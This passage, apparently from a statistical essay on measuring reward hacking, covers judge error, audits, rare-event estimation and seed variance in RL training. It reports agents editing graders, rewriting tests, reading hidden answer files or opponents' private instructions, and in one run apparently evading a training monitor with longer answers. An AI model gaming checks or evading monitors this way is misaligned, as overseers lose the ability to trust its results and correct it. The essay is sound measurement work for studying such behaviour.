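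The Rogan-Gladen correction increases the error in a comparison if the experimenter estimates S and f once and applies them to both sides. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with two models' answers to biology questions, graded by Mistral Large. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The correction divides by S − f, which was small for this judge, so it magnified the effect of any difference between the models' error rates. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but widened the interval to between −64 and +53 points.

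Fiedler recommends reporting S − f for each model and the difference between the two values. This is a useful warning sign, but reports on rare behavior should also give f on its own. Two regimes with false-positive rates of 1% and 3% would differ by only 0.02 on Fiedler's measure. That difference is easy to overlook but, as the example shows, large enough to produce a false finding.

One suspected source of unequal error is a judge's leniency toward models from its own company. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as judges, and both models were also among the agents under test. The study measured the gap between the two judges on agents from other companies, then checked whether it changed on agents from each judge's own company. The gap changed by 0.8 points for the Claude judge and 2.5 for the GPT judge, and neither change was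 statistically significant. A bias of this size would hardly matter in that study, where agents cheated in 57% of episodes, but a 2.5-point bias would exceed the entire difference between exploitation rates of 3% and 1%.

Judges can agree on most verdicts overall and still differ widely on how often a rare behavior occurs. The two BAITBENCH judges agreed on 93.6% of verdicts overall, but on the task where cheating was rarest, one flagged 11.7% of episodes and the other 21.0%.

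### Auditing each regime separately

The remedy is to have humans check a sample from each regime, and to draw the sample separately from the flagged and the unflagged episodes. A simple random sample would contain hardly any exploits. If a is the share of audited flagged episodes that are real exploits, and b the share of audited unflagged episodes that are, then the regime's estimated rate is

q × a + (1 − q) × b.

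This estimate can't be negative, and because each regime has its own a and b, it doesn't assume that the judge performs the same way in every regime. The sample should include episodes from every run of the regime, since the policy in one run may have learned an exploit that the judge doesn't detect.

The labelers shouldn't know which regime an episode came from or what the judge decided. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of product and film recommendations, the labeling form showed the judge's verdict, which pulls labelers toward agreeing with it. Shuffling all the episodes together helps hide the regime, although a labeler may still recognize it by its style. Humans also disagree with one another. The engineers who checked Deshpande and colleagues' transcripts for hacks reached a kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). At least two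 people should therefore label each episode, using written rules for borderline cases such as an agent that opens an answer file but doesn't use it.

Humans can check all the flagged episodes with little work. In a comparison of rates of 1% and 3%, the example judge flags only about 47 of 1,700 episodes. Checking them removes the false positives, to the extent that the humans are right, and reduces the number of episodes needed per model from 1,340 to about 850.

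Unflagged episodes take the most work to audit. If the labelers read 300 from each regime and find no exploits, missed exploits could still raise either rate by as much as 1 percentage point. A confirmed gap of 1.8 points between the regimes would keep its direction, but a gap of half a point might not.

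## Estimating rates too low to count directly

Counting becomes very expensive when a model exploits in fewer than about one episode in a thousand. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compared how often a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote a line of code whose running time could leak a secret, both before and after extra training on secure code. A test of 2,000 samples per model typically found no failures in either, so it couldn't show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand samples to show that it had. Each sample was a single line of code, and agent episodes cost far more. Thaman puts the cost at $5 to $50 per episode on leading commercial models, so 100,000 episodes would cost at least $500,000.

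Three main methods reduce the number of episodes needed. An experimenter can use tasks on which the model exploits more often, extrapolate from the tasks on which it is most likely to exploit, or sample from an altered model and correct for the alteration.

### Harder tasks

Each task in Thaman's benchmark has a standard and a hard variant. The hard variants have 2 to 10 times as much data, tighter time and memory limits and more hidden checks, but offer the same opportunities to cheat. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls (commands the agent issues) on the hard variants and 12 on the standard ones. All 13 models exploited more often on the hard variants, including two that never did so on the standard ones:

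| Model | Standard variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

If increases and decreases were equally likely, 13 increases out of 13 would happen by chance about 1 time in 8,000. The increases for individual models near zero are not statistically significant.

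Roth and colleagues found the same pattern in three games. They raised the difficulty by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Hacking increased steadily across the five difficulty levels for most of the five models. But each model played only 10 games at each level of each game, and a model that hacks in none of 10 games could still have a true rate of 26%. The general trend is therefore much better supported than any single rate.

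Longer tasks may have a similar effect. Thaman linked tasks into chains in which each step needs the previous step's output. Exploitation jumped at chains of five, the shortest length at which the agent has to produce something it can't check for itself, and then leveled off. Longer chains also give the agent more chances to cheat, but that alone would make the rate rise steadily. However, he ran only five chains of each length per model, so the average rate of 8.1% at length five corresponds to about five exploits among 65 chains.

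In Thaman's data, a model that exploits more often than another on hard tasks usually also does so on ordinary ones. Among models with different standard rates, only DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash change order on the hard variants, and their rates are close on both. The size of the difference is less consistent. R1-Zero exploited 23 times as often as V3 on the standard variants but less than 6 times as often on the hard ones.

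A higher exploit rate makes two models easier to distinguish only if the gap between them grows too. If two models exploit in 0.1% and 0.3% of standard episodes, distinguishing them with 80% power takes about 7,800 episodes per model. If harder tasks multiplied both rates by five, about 1,550 would be enough. But a straight line fitted to Thaman's 13 models puts the hard rate at about 2.4 percentage points plus 1.5 times the standard rate. The two models would then exploit in 2.55% and 2.85% of hard episodes, and distinguishing them would take about 46,000 episodes per model. The line is only a rough guide, especially near zero, but hard tasks seem better suited to finding out whether a model exploits at all than to comparing models. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's hard rate of 1.8%, about 165 episodes give a 95% chance of seeing at least one exploit.

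Changing the kind of exploit is riskier than changing the difficulty. Roth and colleagues planted several loopholes in their games. Gemini 3.1 Pro read hidden solution files in 7% of sessions and exploited bugs in the game's code in 8%, compared with 29% and 35% for o3. The order reversed in two-player games, where Gemini read its opponent's private instructions in 34% of sessions and edited the text shown to its opponent in 31%, while o3 never did either. An experimenter who chose a loophole because models often use it could easily misjudge which model uses the loophole she cares about more often.

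### Extrapolating from the most susceptible queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model's probability of misbehaving varies greatly from one query (a single prompt) to another. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from a few queries on which this probability is unusually high. A small test probably won't include those queries, but it may show how quickly the highest probability grows as the number of queries increases. The method has four steps:

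1. For each of m test queries, estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the probability that one sampled answer shows the behavior.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score increases with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, let S be the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
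4. To forecast the highest score among n queries, set S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Then convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel, for which ln S falls linearly.

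Suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. Reducing the share of queries by a factor of ten then multiplies the exponent by 2/3, from −6 to −4. Extending the line applies the same factor to each further tenfold reduction, which gives exponents of −2.67 for the top 0.01% and −1.78 for the top 0.001%. The most susceptible of 100,000 queries should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%.

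The forecast is sensitive to its inputs. If the second measurement had been 10⁻⁴·⁵, the forecast would have been 0.3%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

The main experiments measured how likely a model was to give information about dangerous substances. In most of them, Jones and colleagues chose a fixed target text and calculated its probability directly from the model's token probabilities, which takes much less computation than repeated sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give false reassurance. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell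 curve to all the scores.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

Jones and colleagues also used the same fitted tail to forecast the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behavior. This probability can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce it. For example, if each of 10,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of eliciting the behavior, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

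Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and they always drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution. A benchmark of 20 handmade tasks wouldn't meet that second condition. Exploitation also usually has no fixed target text, because an agent can exploit a task in many ways over many steps, so the experimenter would have to estimate each task's p by running it repeatedly. With 1,000 tasks and 100 attempts at each, she would have to run 100,000 episodes, which is the kind of workload she was trying to avoid. Jones and colleagues suggest giving up early on queries that are unlikely to reach the top ten, which would cut some of those episodes.

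### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling takes episodes from a different model, one that shows the behavior more often, and gives each episode a weight that corrects for the difference. Let P(y) be the probability that the original model produces episode y, and Q(y) the probability that the altered model does. The experimenter runs N episodes with the altered model and calculates

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ over exploits of P(y)/Q(y).

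An episode that the altered model produces 200 times as often as the original therefore counts as 1/200 of an exploit. The estimate is correct on average, as long as the altered model can produce every exploit the original can.

Suppose a model edits the grader in 0.02% of episodes and reads an answer file in another 0.08%, for a total exploit rate of 0.1%. An experimenter alters the model so that both exploits become 200 times as common, at 4% and 16%. In 1,000 episodes of the altered model, she expects 200 exploits. Weighting each by 1/200, or 0.005, gives an estimated original rate of 200 × 0.005/1,000 = 0.1%. In practice, the weights vary, even among episodes of the same kind. The standard error in this example is about 6% of the rate, and direct counting would need about 250,000 episodes to be as precise.

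Now suppose the alteration raises the rate of editing the grader from 0.02% to 20% but lowers the rate of reading the answer file from 0.08% to 0.01%. The weights are 0.001 for editing the grader and 8 for reading the file. In 90% of tests, none of the 1,000 episodes involves the answer file, and the estimate is about 0.02%, five times too low. In most of the remaining tests, one episode involves the file, and the estimate jumps to about 0.82%. The estimates still average out to the true rate of 0.1% over many tests, but almost every individual estimate is badly wrong. Most of the tests also look excellent, because they contain about 200 exploits that all have the same weight.

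Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts that correspond to these examples:

variance = (μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here μ is the true rate, r is the altered model's rate, and D measures how unevenly the alteration amplifies different exploits. D is zero in the first example and about 1,280 in the second. The larger D makes the second example's standard error two and a half times μ, which is more than direct counting would give with the same 1,000 episodes.

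Importance sampling also doesn't correct for a judge's false alarms, which on average inflate the estimate as much as they would a direct count. In the first example, an honest episode has a weight of about 1.25, so one honest episode wrongly labeled as an exploit adds as much to the estimate as 250 real exploits.

### Why long episodes are a problem

The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the weight is a product too:

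P(y)/Q(y) = P(token 1)/Q(token 1) × P(token 2)/Q(token 2) × …

The text that the environment returns cancels out of the weights, because it has the same probability under both models. Small differences at individual tokens accumulate over a long episode. Suppose the two models' probabilities typically differ by 5% at each token, independently and in either direction. After 50 tokens, the weights typically vary by a factor of 1.4, and 1,000 weighted exploits are worth about 880 equally weighted ones. After 1,000 tokens, they are worth about 80. After 10,000 tokens, even a billion weighted exploits would be worth less than one equally weighted exploit, because a few enormous weights dominate the sum.

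One remedy is to alter the model for only part of the episode. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) let the altered model write the beginning of an answer and the original model finish it, so only the beginning affects the weight. They also blend the two models' token probabilities, which keeps the weights closer to one. On 313 harmful requests, their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 0.01%. Five hundred direct samples would have only a 5% chance of showing such a behavior. But they tested single answers, and an agent may decide to exploit thousands of tokens into an episode. The experimenter would have to guess where to apply the alteration.

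### Results for much rarer events

Yang and colleagues train the altered model to make the event more likely, and penalize it for drifting away from the original. When the importance weights become too uneven, the procedure increases the penalty. They tested this on 319 events, most of which were the appearance of a particular token in the output. These events are very different from agent exploitation, but using them made it possible to calculate accurate reference probabilities as low as one in a billion. The models were small (GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters) and the outputs were at most 50 tokens long.

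For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 95% of estimates based on 128 samples from the altered model typically fell within a factor of 15 of the true probability. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after accounting for training the altered model.

The advantage disappears for more common events. In one set of tests, the event was three particular words appearing in order. For a sequence that occurred in 0.26% of outputs, the method used about 60 times as much computation as direct sampling, and it used less only for sequences rarer than roughly 1 in 10,000. Direct counting is therefore the better choice for exploitation rates of 1% and 3%.

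*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to sample high-scoring texts without training an altered model. The method starts with a completed text, cuts it at some point, has the original model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to a score. Repeating this many times produces a sample tilted toward high scores, and combining samples with different amounts of tilt recovers the original distribution. The weights depend only on the score, so they don't contain a long product of token ratios. However, successive texts resemble one another, and the process may take a long time to reach very different ones.

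Dorman and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, by estimating how often it produced text that was very hard to read. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, their method gave much narrower intervals than direct sampling, relative to the estimates, for the rarest outcomes. It also reached outcomes that direct sampling never produced. However, some of these estimates changed by almost 100% when the process ran for twice as long, so they trust only the order of magnitude.

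Readability is a continuous score, which can guide the search. Exploitation is usually yes or no, so the experimenter would need a score for how close an episode came. When Yang and colleagues tried Dorman's method on their own token events, with somewhat more computation than their own method used, it found no events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. (This was a test by the developers of a competing method, but on events with known probabilities.)

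The method of Reichherzer and colleagues may be the most useful for comparing a model before and after training. They create a series of altered models by reversing the change that training made to the token probabilities, going back to the starting model and then beyond it until failures are common. They measure the failure rate at one point in the series, use the token probabilities of the failures found there to estimate how quickly the rate is changing, and extrapolate back to the starting and trained models. They also reweight the same failures by importance sampling. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, and about 1,000 labeled samples were enough for rates near 1 in 100,000. Reweighting was more accurate when failures took a single form, but extrapolation avoided its largest errors when they took several. The method requires full token probabilities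 from both models, which outsiders can get only if the weights are public.

Two other methods avoid altered models by approaching the rare event in stages. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model but use its internal activations to keep moving their budget toward unfinished answers that look likely to reach the event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. For example, six successive stages that each have a 10% chance give a probability of one in a million. Both methods need a signal that the event is getting closer, and a sudden decision to cheat may not provide one.

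### One trained model at a time

All of these methods improve the estimate for one trained model but add no information about other runs of the same training recipe. Importance sampling uses the altered model's results to estimate the rate for the specific model the experimenter started from. The tail that Jones and colleagues fit describes how one model's behavior varies between queries, not between training runs. Results on hard tasks also depend only on what the tested model has learned.

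An experimenter with one model from each regime can therefore do no better than the team in the hypothetical comparison, which knew both models' rates exactly and still found the right ordering only 27% of the time. To learn about more runs, she would have to repeat the estimate and some of the preparation for each one. Reichherzer and colleagues, for instance, found that their extrapolation works over different ranges for different fine-tuned versions of the same model, so they have to find the range separately for each version.

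## Why runs of the same recipe end at different exploitation rates

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model produces during training. If the model never happens to exploit the grader, training cannot reward exploitation, and the run ends with an honest model. But once an exploit receives full marks, exploitation becomes slightly more likely, so the next exploit usually comes sooner. A few random draws can therefore lead two runs of the same recipe to very different exploitation rates.

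### The chance of finding an exploit

Suppose the model exploits with probability p in each training attempt, and a run contains N attempts. The probability that it exploits at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

In *Steering RL Training*, each training step consisted of 16 attempts at each of 16 problems. That is 256 attempts per step, or 51,200 over the 200 steps. At the starting rate of 0.09%, the chance of seeing no exploit in the first ten steps is about 10%, and the chance of seeing none in the whole run is practically zero. The result is very different for rarer exploits:

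| Probability of exploiting in one attempt | Expected exploits in 51,200 attempts | Runs that sample at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 46 | almost all |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 5% |

Luck matters most within a fairly narrow range of p. With this many attempts, the share of runs that find the exploit rises from 10% to 90% as p goes from about 2 to 45 in a million. Outside that range, almost all runs have the same outcome.

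In the hypothetical comparison, 30% of directly trained runs exploit. If every run that found the exploit went on to learn it, a starting probability of 7 in a million per episode would produce that rate. Testing the starting model would hardly help predict the rate, because an experimenter would need about 430,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a single exploit.

### From one exploit to a habit

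How strongly GRPO reinforces an exploit depends on the other attempts at the same problem. In a group of 16, an exploit that passes scores 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average if the other 15 attempts fail, but only one standard deviation above if seven of them also pass. GRPO therefore reinforces the first exploit much more strongly if it happens to occur on a problem that the model can't solve honestly.

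In *Steering RL Training*, the model learned to exploit in all three runs that had the flaw and no countermeasures. The experimenters counted a run as exploiting once a training step contained more exploits than correct solutions, which took about 80 to 100 steps. The model probably produced its first exploit within the first ten steps, so the exploitation rate was growing for most of that time. For example, if the rate grew by 6% per step, it would take about 93 steps to go from 0.09% to 20%, roughly the share of training problems the model could solve at the start.

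The experimenters measured the final rates by sampling 10 answers to each of 113 new problems. They replaced the name `run_tests()` with one of ten similar names so that a model that had only memorized the original name wouldn't count as an exploiter. The average rate was 79%.

Three exploiting runs out of three don't prove that every run would exploit. If only 40% of runs exploited, all three would still do so 6% of the time. The discovery formula is another reason to expect every run to exploit, but the starting rate it uses is uncertain. A rate of 0.09% would correspond to one exploit in 1,130 answers, which has a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.002% to 0.49%. At the bottom of that interval, only 68% of runs would sample an exploit.

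The formula also leaves out several things that affect how a run ends:

- Exploits may cluster in a few problems. If the 0.09% came from a 9% rate on 1% of the problems, the chance of seeing no exploit in ten steps would be 29% instead of 10%, because the 16 attempts at each problem would tend to find it together or miss it together.
- The probability changes during training even before the first exploit, as the model learns to write different code.
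- An exploit can disappear again. Golechha and colleagues describe a run of Olmo-32B that learned to exploit and then lost the habit. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to almost nothing and the model later learned to exploit a second time.
- A run may end before the exploit has spread. Suppose p is 1 in 100,000 and the exploit needs 90 steps to take over after it first appears. About 25% of runs would find it early enough to finish as exploiting runs, and another 15% would stop partway up.

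The formula does not predict the level at which exploitation settles. When *Steering RL Training* changed the prompt to explain that `run_tests()` checks the answer and raises an error on failure, the trained model exploited in only about 21% of answers. The clearer prompt may have reduced exploitation, or this run may have had an unusual seed. The paper trained only one model with this prompt, so its results can't distinguish these explanations.

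### Monitors that worked in some runs and failed in others

The experiment mainly tested countermeasures. A monitor labeled each training attempt as an exploit or not, and the training program then either penalized the flagged attempts or screened them out so that they had no effect on the model. Each combination of monitor and countermeasure had three training runs.

With a perfect monitor, both countermeasures worked. Models trained with penalties exploited in about 0% of test answers, and models trained with screening in 0.9%. In most runs with imperfect monitors, exploitation either stayed near zero or rose to 40 to 60%.

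With a penalty and a monitor that gave the wrong label 10% of the time, one run out of three exploited. The average exploitation rate was 15%, but probably no run was near 15%. If two runs were close to zero, the third was at about 45%.

The experimenters traced this breakout to the size of the penalty. A wrong answer in the correct format earned 0.5 points, and passing the tests added 3. The penalty canceled those 3 points whenever the monitor caught an exploit, so the average exploit earned

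0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

which is more than an honest failure. This calculation applies equally to the two runs that didn't break out. At the starting rate, a run would contain about 46 exploits, of which the monitor would miss about five. A few rewarded exploits are apparently not always enough to start the growth. In the run that did break out, several exploits slipped past at around step 50, and by step 100 they made up about 20% of attempts.

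Screening failed in a different way. One run used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the monitor, which was less accurate on long answers. As the model's answers grew to over 1,000 tokens, the monitor began to flag nearly all of them. Very few attempts were left to learn from, and soon almost all of those were exploits the monitor had missed. The model may have learned to evade the monitor by writing longer answers, but the evidence comes from only one run, and answers in the other runs never grew nearly as long.

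These outcomes make it hard to rank the countermeasures. Exploitation exceeded 20% in four of the 15 runs with screening and one of the 15 with penalties, a difference with a p-value of 0.33 by Fisher's exact test. The experimenters also noticed that penalties worked better with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, than with a monitor that was wrong 10% of the time, even though the probe was wrong about 20% of the time. They suggest that the probe might detect early signs of exploitation. That is possible, but exploitation broke out in none of the three runs with the probe and one of the three with the monitor, and a single breakout would produce this difference even if the two worked equally well.

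### Imitation can plant the exploit first

In the runs described so far, reinforcement learning started from a model that had never been taught to exploit. A student model trained to imitate a teacher may have already learned to exploit before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it. It can cheat by rewriting the test to always pass or by changing the target.

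Two of eight small models learned to cheat when trained directly with reinforcement learning. For the other models, the experimenters added an imitation stage. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, had passed by cheating.

After imitating this data, the models still almost never cheated. But once reinforcement learning began, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B started cheating within 100 steps, and their cheating rates peaked at 80 to 90%. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before imitation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning.

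The discovery formula may explain this. If imitation raised the probability of an exploit from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a short test of the student would probably still find nothing, but over 51,200 attempts, the share of runs that sample the exploit would rise from 40% to nearly 100%. The form of the cheating also suggests that the student had copied it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement alone, changed the target every time.

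Imitation did not have this effect on every model. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models remained below 20%. In another experiment with 2,000 examples, Khalifa and colleagues varied the share that contained cheating. Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate leveled off at about 19% when the share was 5%, and at 45 to 52% when it was 10% or 20%. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% at all three shares, but more slowly at 5%.

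The reported explanation for these differences is the share of cheating examples, because everything else was the same. However, each condition seems to have been run only once. The pattern across three models makes a real effect likely, but differences between individual models are less certain. Two of the eight models cheated without imitation, which is about what eight runs of a single recipe would produce if each had a 25% chance of finding the exploit.

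In the hypothetical comparison, the distilled regime ends with imitation, so the lottery takes place earlier, while the teacher is training.

### Testing whether runs share one rate

Researchers worried about seeds before language model agents existed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average performance. The two curves looked like the results of different algorithms, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016. That p-value probably overstates how unlikely the difference was, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so even the most extreme split would come up by chance about 0.8% of the time. Still, the example shows that the average of five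 runs can be far from the recipe's true average.

To find out whether runs differ by more than sampling noise, an experimenter can test the hypothesis that they all share one rate. Suppose each run has n test episodes and run i has kᵢ exploits. Let p̂ be the rate over all runs together. She calculates

X² = Σ (kᵢ − np̂)² / [np̂(1 − p̂)].

Each term of X² divides the squared difference between a run's observed and expected counts by the binomial variance. If R runs share one rate, X² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom, so it averages about R − 1. For two such runs, it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

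Golechha and colleagues provide data for such a test. They trained four models on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and research papers, that described three ways to exploit a coding environment. They then ran reinforcement learning on each model with two seeds and a prompt that didn't mention the exploits. Olmo-7B and Olmo-32B learned to exploit the environment with both seeds, while GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B never did. When the team accidentally combined the documents with a prompt that described the exploits, all four models learned them. This fits the discovery formula, since a model is more likely to try an exploit that its prompt describes.

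The runs that learned to exploit differed in how they behaved elsewhere. The table gives their scores on Frame Colleague, a test of misaligned behavior, rather than their exploitation rates. The p-values assume 100 episodes per run because every score on this test is a whole percentage, while scores on another test come in half-points.

| Model and training | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | X² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
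| Olmo-7B, documents only | 65% | 39% | 13.5 | 0.0002 |
| Olmo-7B, documents and prompt | 44% | 71% | 14.9 | 0.0001 |
| Olmo-32B, documents only | 25% | 15% | 3.1 | 0.08 |

For the first row, the expected count is 52 in each run, and each observed count differs from it by 13. Sampling noise very rarely produces a gap that large. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed number of episodes, because the difference would still be significant at the 5% level with only 30 episodes per run. The two Olmo-32B runs might share one rate.

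Some of these gaps may come from when the team saved the checkpoint (a copy of the model during training) it tested for each run, rather than from the seeds. The team chose each checkpoint by hand, from soon after exploitation peaked.

Whether Olmo-7B learns to exploit also seems to vary. Without a KL penalty, it did not learn the exploits in the team's main set of runs, where the prompt described them, but it did in a separate comparison. A reader who commented on the work had trained the same model and found 100% exploitation after 300 steps. One of the authors replied that different settings could explain this. Different seeds could also explain it.

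### Runs with only a few exploits

The chi-square approximation is poor when exploits are rare, but an exact test is simple for two runs with equal numbers of episodes. If the runs share one low rate, each exploit is about equally likely to come from either run. The probability that all of five exploits come from the same run is then 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. For six exploits, it is about 3%. The test therefore needs at least six exploits in total to reject a shared rate at the 5% level, however many episodes the runs contain.

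The same idea works for more than two runs. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) describes robot arms trained by imitation to put a ball in a basket. Four seeds of one recipe succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10 attempts. If the seeds shared one success rate, every way of distributing the 21 successes among the 40 attempts would be equally likely, and 2.2% of those ways would give a split between seeds at least as improbable as the observed one.

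On its own this would be weak evidence, because Cowling ran 20 such tests and about one should have a p-value below 5% by chance. But the recordings showed that the runs differed mainly in whether the arm started moving. When trained on more data, four seeds of the same recipe failed to move the arm at all in 8, 7, 4 and 0 out of 10 attempts (p = 0.001). Once the arm started, their success rates were similar. Most of the difference between seeds therefore came from one early step, as it does when runs differ in whether they discover an exploit.

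Cowling also tested some models twice, and the two scores differed by an average of 2 successes out of 10. A gap of that size between two seeds could therefore be noise. In another recipe, however, one seed scored 0 out of 10 on both tests, while the other scored 6.

### Recipes whose runs hardly differ

Not every recipe produces large differences between runs. For two of Cowling's recipes, the seeds differed about as much as chance would predict, though Cowling points out that 10 attempts per test can rule out only large differences.

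Reinforcement learning can also give consistent results. Liu, Sun and Tan (2026), in *DAGent*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions by searching documents and the web. Their main method raised the model's accuracy on one test from 40.0% to 49.6%, averaged over three seeds, with a standard deviation between seeds of 1.0 point. Across all methods and tests, the standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points. This is unsurprising if the model could already do the task fairly often, because every run would then have had plenty of successes to reinforce from the start instead of having to wait for a rare one.

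How much runs vary also depends on what the experimenter measures. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) used one recipe with three seeds to train a model to reason in Greek by imitating examples. The three runs reached accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, and failed to give the final answer in the requested form in 10%, 41% and 3% of cases. Yet the typical reasoning trace was entirely in Greek in all three runs, so an experimenter who measured only the language would have concluded that the seed made no difference.

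Similar task accuracy across runs is weak evidence that their exploitation rates are similar. Two coding models can solve the same share of problems honestly even though only one has learned to replace the tests when it can't solve a problem.

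## What more episodes can and cannot tell about a training regime

An estimate of a regime's mean exploitation rate has two sources of error. The experimenter trains only a few of the runs the regime could produce, and tests each one on a limited number of episodes.

### The variance of a regime's mean rate

Suppose she trains k runs and tests each on n episodes. (In earlier formulas k counted exploits, but from here on it counts runs.) Each run has its own true exploitation rate p. These rates vary around the regime's mean μ with variance τ², the between-run variance. She estimates μ by averaging the observed rates of her k runs, and that average varies for two reasons:

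- Even if she knew every run's rate exactly, the average would depend on which k runs she happened to get. This contributes a variance of τ²/k.
- The observed rate of a run with true rate p has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, because she sees only n episodes. Averaging over k runs turns this into E[p(1 − p)]/(kn), where E is the average over the regime's runs.

By the law of total variance, the two contributions add up:

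variance of the estimated mean = τ²/k + E[p(1 − p)]/(kn).

This has the same form as the earlier formula for repeated attempts at the same tasks, with runs in place of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive that earlier formula for one agent's success rate in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

The number of episodes per run, n, appears only in the episode term. However large n becomes, τ²/k stays where it was.

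In the hypothetical comparison, 30% of directly trained runs exploit in 10% of episodes and the others never do. So τ² = 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.10² = 0.0021, and E[p(1 − p)] = 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.027. The table shows the standard error for five runs, and its last column shows the standard error the experimenter would calculate if she treated all episodes as independent.

| Episodes per run | Total episodes | True standard error | Naive standard error |
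|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 3.10 points | 2.41 points |
| 100 | 500 | 2.18 points | 0.76 points |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 2.06 points | 0.24 points |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 2.05 points | 0.08 points |

Increasing the number of episodes per run from 100 to 10,000 barely improves the estimate. It still shrinks the naive standard error by a factor of ten, so the error bars become more misleading as episodes are added.

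For five distilled students with 1,000 episodes each, the standard error is 1.35 points. The gap between the two regimes then has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is larger than the true gap of 2 points. Treating the 10,000 episodes as independent would give a standard error of 0.28 points for the gap, so the expected gap would be seven standard errors.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

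The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total episode-level variance that lies between runs:

ρ = τ²/(τ² + E[p(1 − p)]).

The denominator equals μ(1 − μ), the variance of a single episode's outcome in a randomly chosen run. For direct training, ρ = 0.0021/0.0291, or about 0.072.

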